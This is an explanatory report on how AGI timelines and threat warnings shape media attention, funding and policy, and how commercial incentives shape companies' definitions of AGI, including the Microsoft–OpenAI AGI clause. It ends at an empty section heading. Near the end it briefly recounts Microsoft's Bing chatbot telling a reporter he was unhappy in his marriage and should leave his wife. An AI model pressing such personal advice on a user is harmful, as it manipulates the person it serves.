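# How AGI Timelines and Threat Warnings Affect Media Attention, Funding and Policy, and How Commercial Incentives Shape AGI Talk

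## What AGI talk is and how it could move attention and money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither term has an agreed test. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft also agreed on a test of $100 billion in profit. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites researchers who thought in 2023 that existing language models already qualified as AGI, and others who think such models never will.

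Much public talk about AGI concerns when it will come and what harm it might do. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Early in 2026, for example, Elon Musk told the financier Laurence Fink that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. Hendrix (2026) opened a podcast, *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, with the clip. Threat framing means presenting AI mainly as a danger, whether the feared outcome is human extinction, loss of control or a rival nation reaching AGI first. People often discuss the promise and the threat together. When OpenAI launched in 2015, its founders wrote that the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it might do were both hard to imagine.

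If AGI talk changes what people believe, it could also change what they fund and what laws they pass. Many critics of the AI industry are sure it does.

### How the term spread

Forecasts of AGI predate the term. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*. The earliest known use of "AGI" is in a 1997 paper, now in the Foresight Institute's archive, in which the Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud warned about future weapons. He feared that secret and fast-changing arsenals would shorten decision times and lead to large-scale rearmament.

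Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did the most to spread the term, learned of that paper only years later. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin needed a new title for their book on broadly capable AI because the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel admits in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he "didn't love it tremendously", but he used it, and a small research community with its own conferences took it up.

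Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and in 2011 he estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. OpenAI spread the term among investors and the business press with its 2018 charter, which commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that these companies first used the term as shorthand for machines that would rival people and later made it central to their marketing.

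OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of AGI. By then newspapers around the world were covering the subject.

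### The loop from claims to money

Critics see a loop in this history. Heaven (2025) made a version of this argument in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review. The argument has five steps, which are worth considering separately because evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next.

AGI talk starts when someone claims, for example, that AGI is two years away or that it could kill everyone. Belsunces Gonçalves told Hendrix that few people have the legitimacy, or the access to platforms, to start a wave of hype (public promises or warnings that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or resources).

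The press then repeats the claim. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who also spoke to Hendrix, said that when Altman makes a very big statement, journalists cover it because they want people to click on the article. The South African journalist Marché Arends was harsher and called many fellow journalists "stenographers". Bareis added that rebutting a claim also publicizes it, a problem close to what the scholar Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype".

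The beliefs of voters, officials and investors change next. Investors may put money in without being convinced that AGI is near, because they see a small chance of an enormous return or suspect that other investors are about to rush in.

Money and policy then follow. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion project to build computing infrastructure. The AI Now Institute says the US government, under both Biden and Trump, has enabled the race to AGI through investment, executive action and a reluctance to regulate.

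Finally, the people who gained make the next claim, with more authority because they now have more computing power, more staff and probably a better model. The AI Now Institute argues that the constant promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into the computing that the biggest firms depend on. It says warnings of extinction often have the same effect, since they present AI as all-powerful and strengthen the case for outrunning China.

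This account is plausible, but the AI Now Institute supports it with quotations and examples and does not measure how much money any claim brought in. Any step could fail on its own. Newspapers might print a forecast that their readers ignore, or investors might read the forecast but buy because of last quarter's revenue. Threat warnings could also work against the company that gives them, because a legislator who believes the warning might restrict that company, and the 2023 letter called for that kind of restriction. The loop would work just as well if every speaker were sincere, so evidence that it exists would not show that the warnings are a sales technique.

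### Promises that help bring about what they describe

Sociologists were studying this sort of process decades before ChatGPT. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. He examined a research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations set the research agenda and protected the project. He also studied the rise of membrane technology, where a social world formed around something that might one day exist, and the international race to build high-definition television.

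Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the mechanism as a cycle. People begin with a vague picture of a possible world. To pursue it, they have to specify what the technology must do, and that list of functions justifies a budget and a project sheltered from ordinary competition. The results prompt new promises, which restart the cycle. The gap between promise and technology may narrow each time, but Borup and Konrad stress that it does not always.

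The same step is easy to imagine with AGI. "AGI is possible" becomes "we need a larger data centre", and once a rival has one, the data centre seems necessary for survival. The vagueness of the term may make this step easier. Borup and Konrad observed that "nanotechnology" served as an umbrella term for existing work in physics and chemistry, and that it drew those researchers together even though some found the label confining. The term "AGI" has also brought together people who agree on much less than the shared name suggests.

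A second pattern in this literature is the cycle of hype and disappointment, in which expectations build, lose their power to coordinate people, and sometimes return in a different form. The Expectations Network, which scholars in the field founded in 2002, notes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to eventual outcomes. By 2006 the approach was established enough to be introduced in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

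In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that researchers should study how people use the future in the present "to marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty", instead of looking into the future themselves. Their most important caution for AGI is to separate a picture of the future from its actual effects. Many confident forecasts have failed because the materials did not work as expected or the public was unimpressed. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect AGI talk to attract allies and funding, but it doesn't estimate the size of this effect or predict whether the technology will work.

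It also fits threats less well than promises. Borup and Konrad noticed that positive expectations outweigh negative ones in most technical fields. AGI is unusual in this respect because some of the people building it are also among the most vocal about its dangers.

### AGI as "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves tries to explain that oddity. He describes ordinary hype as gathering around a product or a breakthrough. People rush in because the opportunity seems about to close, and disappointment usually follows. What he calls deep hype lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, which makes its promises "nearly impossible to verify in the present". AGI can then seem near enough to justify investment today but far enough off that nobody can say the promise has failed. Fear sustains this hype as hope does, since a possible catastrophe also holds attention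 and makes the developers look like responsible guardians.

He finds uncertainty in nine areas. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined things that they accept as more than fiction because scientists and engineers present them. Venture capitalists, who back young companies in the hope of very large returns, have reason to encourage such stories, and he argues that they push founders to overpromise.

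The concept helps explain why a missed forecast need not end the enthusiasm, but it is weaker as evidence for the loop. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on selected statements by prominent people, without measuring how typical those statements are or comparing AGI with a technology that raised money without grand promises. He says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not check the dates of the forecasts against the dates of the funding rounds.

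Some of his own examples are also easier to check than the theory suggests, because they give dates. Legg named 2028. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". When forecasters avoid being proved wrong, it is more often because nobody said beforehand what would count as AGI.

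He also makes mistakes about the history. He credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining "AGI" and treats Goertzel's politics as important, but Goertzel credits Legg and acknowledges that Gubrud used the term earlier. He puts the pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony, although the dates he gives place it almost eight weeks before. That error matters because his argument is about which events led to which.

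The larger problem is his premise that AGI is not technically feasible. Many researchers also had doubts in early 2025. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But AI has advanced very quickly since then, so those opinions are dated. To the extent that the bold forecasts come true, the statements he collected gave early notice of a real development, even if they also benefited the people who made them.

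### Why real progress makes the loop hard to test

The main obstacle to testing the loop is what statisticians call a common cause: AI progress would make coverage, investment, concern and AGI claims rise together even if the claims had no effect. If nobody at an AI company had ever mentioned AGI, a program that could suddenly hold a conversation or write working software would still have made headlines, attracted investors and frightened some people. Progress also gives executives and campaigners more reason to talk about AGI.

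In early 2023, the Microsoft deal, the pause letter and the Senate hearing all came within six months of ChatGPT's release. The product alone, without any AGI talk, might explain each of them.

Adjusting for technical progress is difficult because AGI talk can contribute to that progress. If earlier promises raised the money that trained a better model, a researcher who subtracts the progress will underestimate the talk's effect. Claims can also contain real information, since an executive who has seen an unreleased model may know something that investors do not. Investors who respond to that executive's forecast may be learning about the model rather than being misled.

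Promises about AI and fear of a rival can apparently bring in public money ahead of results. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI, amid hopes for new military abilities and fears that Japan would dominate the field. The AI Now Institute calls the programme a failure even on its own terms. But nobody knows how much the government would have spent on military computing without those hopes and fears.

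Researchers have four main tools for studying the individual steps. Surveys measure what people believe, and repeated surveys can track changes. But if worry about AI rises in a month when a famous scientist issued a warning and a new chatbot appeared, researchers can't tell from the survey alone how much each contributed. Asking people for their reasons does not fully solve this because, as Brown and Michael point out, people commonly revise their memory of old expectations to fit what happened. An investor explaining in 2026 why they made a purchase in 2023 is liable to do the same.

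In a content analysis, researchers code a large set of articles by topic, source and framing. They can measure how often newspapers report a company's forecast, whom they quote, and whether anyone challenges the forecast. This provides good evidence about the second step of the loop but almost none about the third, because it doesn't show how readers interpreted the articles or whether they read past the headline.

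Experiments are the best way to rule out the common cause. A researcher randomly assigns some people to read a warning about AGI and others to read something else. Both groups live in a world with the same AI systems, so any difference in their answers must come from the text or from chance. But these experiments are artificial. Most record what people say a few minutes after reading one text, not after three years of headlines, and researchers can't randomly assign AGI forecasts to a stock market or a parliament.

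An event study can measure how markets react to AGI talk. It compares the change in price around a piece of news with how the price would normally have moved. A short window helps separate the effect of the talk from that of technical progress, which seldom jumps in the same hour as an interview. The method works less well when a company announces a forecast and a product together, and it can't be used on private start-ups, which have no traded price. A price jump shows that investors took the news seriously, but not that the news was exaggerated. The method also can't detect beliefs that investors adopt gradually over several years, because these produce no jump.

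## Competing definitions of AGI and the money that hangs on them

AI companies define AGI so differently that the same system can meet one definition but not another. For almost seven years, one of these definitions was part of a contract and helped determine how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology.

### What the companies mean

OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without explaining how to measure "most". Counting tasks, jobs or wages could give three different answers, and excluding physical work would change each of them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which a system might satisfy without being able to do anyone's job.

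The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Taken literally, the promise could have obliged OpenAI to stop competing if it believed a rival's short timeline.

Google DeepMind has no single threshold for AGI. In 2023 its researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A system doesn't need a body to score well, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while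 a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the grade below "Competent". Since even that grade has AGI in its name, Google can truthfully describe the same system both as a kind of AGI and as far short of what most people mean by the term.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated a definition he first gave in 2024. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person working remotely can do through a computer, more skilfully than the most capable people in the world, and could spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is the most demanding of the companies' definitions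 and also the most specific, because outsiders could check many of its parts separately.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talks about superintelligence rather than AGI, but he changed what the word means. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he describes an assistant that knows its users deeply and helps them reach their own goals, but he gives no test for superintelligence. He says others in the industry, whom he doesn't name, want instead to automate all valuable work and leave people living on "a dole of its output". He also expects devices such as glasses, which Meta sells, to become people's main computers. TechSpot noted that the letter came out just before Meta's quarterly results.

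Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made headlines in March 2026 by saying that AGI already existed. He was answering a question that used what Fortune (2026) called a very unusual metric. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asked how long it would be before AI could essentially do Huang's job, which he defined as starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. An AI agent might make a simple app that a few billion people pay 50 cents to use, and the business might fold soon afterwards. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so the standard he thought AI had met was much easier than doing his job.

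### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Before the $10 billion deal of 2023, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz (2026). When the partnership began, OpenAI said it would pay for computing by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The term "pre-AGI" mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as the programmer Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Faster progress in OpenAI's research could therefore cause its largest backer to lose access to the results sooner.

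The 36-page contract from 2019 became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI. The two companies had copied it almost word for word from the charter and added nothing that would help a judge decide whether a particular system qualified.

The $100 billion profit test came from a later agreement, in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate that sum, which was roughly the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors. The test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a definition of intelligence, which is how critics have mocked it. Microsoft couldn't lose its rights before OpenAI was at least capable of paying its early backers everything it owed them. The test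 still left room for argument because it referred to the ability to generate the profits, not money already earned.

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Each side's technical opinion matched its interests under the contract. That may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's executives had also seen more of their own unreleased work than Nadella had.

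On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft settled for a while the question of who decides when AGI has been reached. Until then, OpenAI could apparently declare it on its own. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). In the announcement, Microsoft didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would decide.

The new agreement also reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and would no longer be the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to software developers. OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would expire in 2030 anyway. A declaration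 would still have helped OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, but Microsoft had less to lose from one. Microsoft now held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nolan (2025) concluded in Fortune that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

The panel never ruled on a declaration of AGI. On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. GeekWire cites a report of a $38 billion cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement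 doesn't mention AGI, and Willison reads it as the end of the clause. Both companies seem to have preferred a fixed date and a maximum sum to payments that depended on a disputed definition of AGI.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon in February 2026 briefly appeared to include a new AGI clause. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion later. GeekWire found that a stock market listing or an undisclosed milestone could force Amazon to make the second payment. The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* had already suggested that the milestone might be AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That rules out another contract like Microsoft's, but not a payment triggered by AGI.

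Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July, although OpenAI still hadn't gone public. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, notes that Amazon didn't disclose in its filing which milestones triggered the payment. Amazon was also free to buy the shares early, so the payment isn't evidence that anyone secretly declared AGI.

### One system under four definitions

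GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of definition.

| Definition | Has AGI arrived? | Who gains or loses from that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Under the 2019 contract, this answer would have protected Microsoft's rights. Since April 2026 it has made no difference to what either company owes the other. |
| DeepMind's levels | Yes at "Emerging", and arguably at "Competent" | OpenAI gains prestige. Google gains little from a competitor's high grade. |
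| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not yet | Anthropic can still tell investors and legislators that the most important models are yet to come. |
| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Yes, as Huang interprets it | Nvidia gains if customers buy chips to run agents that they expect to build businesses. |

Astra fails the charter's test mainly because so much paid work is physical or must be done in person. If the test counted only computer work, the result would be much closer. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had a reason to argue for counting only computer work, while Microsoft would have had a reason to insist on including jobs such as nursing and construction.

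DeepMind's scale is easier for Astra to meet because it doesn't require a body. A "Competent" system has to match only the median skilled adult on most tasks. Astra is well beyond that in mathematics and programming, though it's harder to say how it compares in work that people learn over months on the job. Amodei's definition is much stricter. Astra can work for long periods without supervision and run in many copies, but it doesn't surpass the world's best people at everything they do on a computer. Huang's definition is the easiest to meet because it requires only that an agent could, with luck, create a billion-dollar company.

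### What different speakers gain

A laboratory that is raising capital does best if AGI seems close but hasn't arrived. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) shows the sums involved. Investors at that price are presumably counting on much larger earnings, and if OpenAI announced that AGI was already here, they might ask where those earnings were. Amodei's estimate that powerful AI could be one to two years away also suits a company raising capital. But he wrote that it could be considerably further off, and he gave technical reasons for his view, including the steady improvement of AI systems as companies add computing power. His financial interest is a reason to check those arguments, but it doesn't refute them.

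Huang's business depends less on any milestone. Nvidia profits if customers find AI useful now and expect to need far more computing soon. At a Milken Institute (2026) event in May, he said the computation AI requires had grown about a thousandfold in two years, and that chips Nvidia sold four or five years ago were rising in price "faster than good wine". Fear of AI is less useful to him, and he told Fridman that predictions about AI replacing radiologists had gone too far and scared people away from a profession that now has a shortage.

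As a cloud partner, Microsoft had an unusual reason to want AGI to be distant or impossible to define, because AGI could end its rights. That reason weakened in October 2025, when the new agreement also allowed it to pursue AGI alone, and disappeared in April 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft was building its own advanced models by June. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) said the company wanted to prove it could achieve superintelligence without OpenAI. Microsoft went from doubting AGI to pursuing superintelligence as its contract changed. AI also improved a great deal over the same period, which could have changed minds at Microsoft even without a new contract.

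Researchers with a rival approach gain if AGI is far off, or at least if language models can't reach it, because investors then have a reason to fund something else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised the industry's reliance on language models. His definition of AGI in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Unreliability is one of his main complaints about current systems, so his definition and his criticism support each other.

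Musk, who owns a competing AI company, would gain if OpenAI declared AGI early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that, in early discussions, OpenAI's for-profit arm was to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". If a court accepted that as a binding commitment, OpenAI could lose its for-profit business by declaring AGI.

Calling AGI a meaningless term can help anyone who has missed a forecast or signed an awkward contract. But people aren't necessarily insincere when their statements match their financial interests. Their beliefs may have led them to those interests, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, and people who doubt language models are more likely to work on alternatives.

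### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

Altman said in 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, and OpenAI has since used it less. On April 26, 2026, the day before the Microsoft clause ended, the company published new principles. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counted two mentions of AGI, down from 12 in the 2018 charter, and noted that the promise to stop competing with a project closer to AGI was gone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new document as more political and more focused on the present.

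Executives now talk more about superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, November 30, 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each further step.

A suspicious reader might see this as changing the goal. If investors begin to ask why AGI hasn't made them rich, a company can promise something bigger, and "superintelligence" as Zuckerberg uses it is even harder to test for than AGI. The contract may also have made executives wary of the older term, though Altman called "AGI" unhelpful while the clause was still in force and OpenAI reportedly stood to gain from using the term. Another, simpler explanation is that once systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others, the term is no longer much use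 for describing what they can do, and people need another name for what might come next.

### A vague term can still name a goal

Researchers who defend the term can reply that science often starts with an imprecise goal. Biologists, for example, study life without an agreed definition of it. AI researchers can likewise pursue systems with the breadth of human ability while they argue about what counts as AGI. A definition written before anyone had used a capable chatbot may well need to change.

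Some researchers have tried to make AGI measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten areas taken from research on human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory an especially weak area. Google DeepMind made a similar attempt in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and rarely include sound comparisons with human performance. Neither approach measures economic value, so a high score wouldn't have settled whether AGI had been reached under Microsoft's contract.

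The objection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* is harder to answer because it concerns the field's aims as well as its measurements. The paper collects definitions that describe different goals rather than stages of one goal. Marcus's requires roughly human ability, while another requires AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people, which many would call superintelligence. Researchers who think they share a goal may therefore be working towards quite different things.

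Revising a definition is reasonable, but it matters who revises it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits DeepMind's levels with making it harder to shift the criteria for AGI, since a scale with several grades doesn't depend on one yes-or-no answer. But it objects that no set procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain tied to the company that wrote them. Google therefore helps set the standard used to judge its own models. A fixed set of tests reduces that problem, because outsiders can run it on Astra and compare the result with GPT-5's 57 percent, whatever OpenAI or Google calls the system.

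## How company claims become news

Most people never read an AI company's blog, so they learn about its AGI claims from the news. Those claims usually reach a newsroom through a product launch, an interview or an open letter, and someone outside the newsroom picks the date and much of the wording. The journalist decides what to check, who else to call and what to put in the headline.

Qualifications can disappear when a claim is shortened to a headline. Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived, for example, depended on an unusually easy test. A headline has room for "Nvidia chief says AGI is here" but not for an explanation of the test.

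### Who supplies the story

The best-known count of where AI stories come from predates ChatGPT by four years. In 2018, Oxford researchers examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk.

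Industry also supplied 33 percent of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. (The institute's summary gives the 33 percent as a share of articles, while *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by its director, Rasmus Nielsen, gives it as a share of individual sources.) Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a given problem. In a companion analysis, the same team argued that British coverage had built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a group of technologies that could solve nearly any problem. If so, readers were getting used to the idea of AGI well before most of them had seen the term.

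Nielsen reports a similar result from Canada, where newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Later evidence on sources is less direct. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* says AI coverage still follows announcements of new models and studies.

Covering a launch takes little work because the company provides the date, the pictures and an executive to quote. A reporter with no technical background can file the story the same afternoon. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British research, noted that AI coverage had developed while news organisations were cutting specialist reporting, including on science and technology.

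The expertise that remains is concentrated in a few people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 AI articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, and another in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. With so few people explaining AI, one prominent scientist's change of mind can look like a change in the whole field.

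### What access costs a reporter

Steven Levy, who has covered technology for more than four decades, told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that in 1984 he could call Microsoft, say he was coming and end up in Bill Gates's office with no press officer in the room. Now, he said, even a four-person start-up may have a public relations firm that wants to sit in on the interview.

AI companies are more welcoming than most because, in Levy's words, they "want their stories told". For a profile of Anthropic, he sat in on meetings and interviewed Dario Amodei several times. In return, he gives a company what he calls a fair hearing. He tells it where the story is heading and lets it make its case, but he also talks to its critics. He doesn't consider this favourable treatment, and his article on Microsoft's revival also covered complaints about its anticompetitive behaviour.

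Still, a reporter who wants to keep getting access has a reason to be gentle, and even fair coverage may not be enough to keep it. After Levy published his book on Facebook, the company told him that he had done a fair job but that nobody would ever get such access again. Mark Zuckerberg now prefers podcasts, where the questions can be easy. One host asked him where he had gone to college. Huang also made his AGI remark on a podcast. Executives who can reach a large audience this way need newspapers less, so reporters have less to bargain with.

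It's hard to tell how much access distorts coverage, because a finished article doesn't show which questions the reporter decided not to ask. A reporter who writes a sympathetic profile may also sincerely hold that view. Levy told CJR that he doesn't think AI is overhyped, and that anyone who uses a language model can see what has changed.

Uncritical interviews have misled readers before. WNYC Studios' *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* replays a news report that the median Uber driver in New York earned $90,000 a year for a 40-hour week. The US Federal Trade Commission later found that Uber had exaggerated what drivers could earn in some cities, and Uber agreed to a settlement that provided nearly $20 million for drivers. Pay records could settle what drivers earned, but a reporter who hears that AGI is two years away has no such records to request, so it matters more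 whom else the reporter quotes.

### The pull of a negative headline

Editors also have a commercial reason to prefer bad news, and a large set of experiments gives some idea of how strong it is. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed data from Upworthy, a website known for its viral headlines. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many people clicked on each. The data covered 22,743 experiments, about 105,000 variations and 5.7 million clicks. The researchers discarded experiments that hadn't varied the headline, which left 12,448.

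In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one extra negative word would mean about 142 clicks per 10,000 views instead of 139. The difference would be noticeable on a site with millions of readers, but it is small.

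Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but found that they reduced clicks. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. An editor who wanted readers might therefore do better with a headline about people losing their jobs than with one about human extinction.

That is only a guess, because Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news and its tests ended years before ChatGPT. Each experiment also compared different wordings of a single story, so the results can't show whether an editor would gain more by running a story about extinction or one about a new phone.

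People click on news in private but share it in front of their friends, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) notes that if people prefer to share bad news, journalists have an incentive to produce more of it.

### What changed when ChatGPT appeared

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, and found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in the paper's abstract.

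They then used a program to label every semantic frame in the sentences about AI. A semantic frame is a standard type of situation, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk, and one sentence can contain several. Danger-related frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames.

Those percentages look small because the total includes every other kind of frame. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 percent to 44.8 percent. Some of that increase may have occurred because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the launch, up from 8.8, which gave it more chances to contain a danger frame.

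The amount of coverage changed much more than its tone. Multiplying the monthly averages by these shares gives about 50 articles a month with a danger frame before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the later figure would still have been about 317, so readers would have seen many more warnings even without a change in tone.

The warnings did become darker. Frames in which someone gives a warning tripled as a share of the total. Two annotators read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from each period, and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Specific abuses such as fraud accounted for much of the change, but vague threats also roughly doubled, to 28 percent of the sentences by one annotator's count and 30.5 percent by the other's.

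Real events must explain part of this, since a program that can write a convincing fraudulent email is a new danger.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, focuses more on the people making the claims. He read chatbot companies' websites, statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He identifies four elements of the hype: presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge, panic about their uncanny behaviour, a spectacle of battling companies, and talk of apocalypse or salvation.

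OpenAI's page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the first version of ChatGPT couldn't look up information. Within days, Musk both praised ChatGPT and warned about it, calling it "scary good" and saying that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off.

Journalists did more than repeat such claims. In February 2023 the Times reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife, a story Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted. Bareis also argues that the Times used the language of battle more than the executives did. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told Roose that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was less reluctant to use it, and announced at the launch of the new Bing that "a race starts today".

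Bareis shows well how a story took shape, but his method can't show how common that story was. From several hundred search results, he kept the articles that focused on what chatbots could do or included interviews with the people on his list, and such a sample will contain plenty of bold claims. He also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so calling the coverage hype assumes that the claims were wrong. One of his reasons for thinking they were wrong is that language models are unsuited to logic, which is hard to defend now that systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra are so strong in mathematics.

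### The two open letters of 2023

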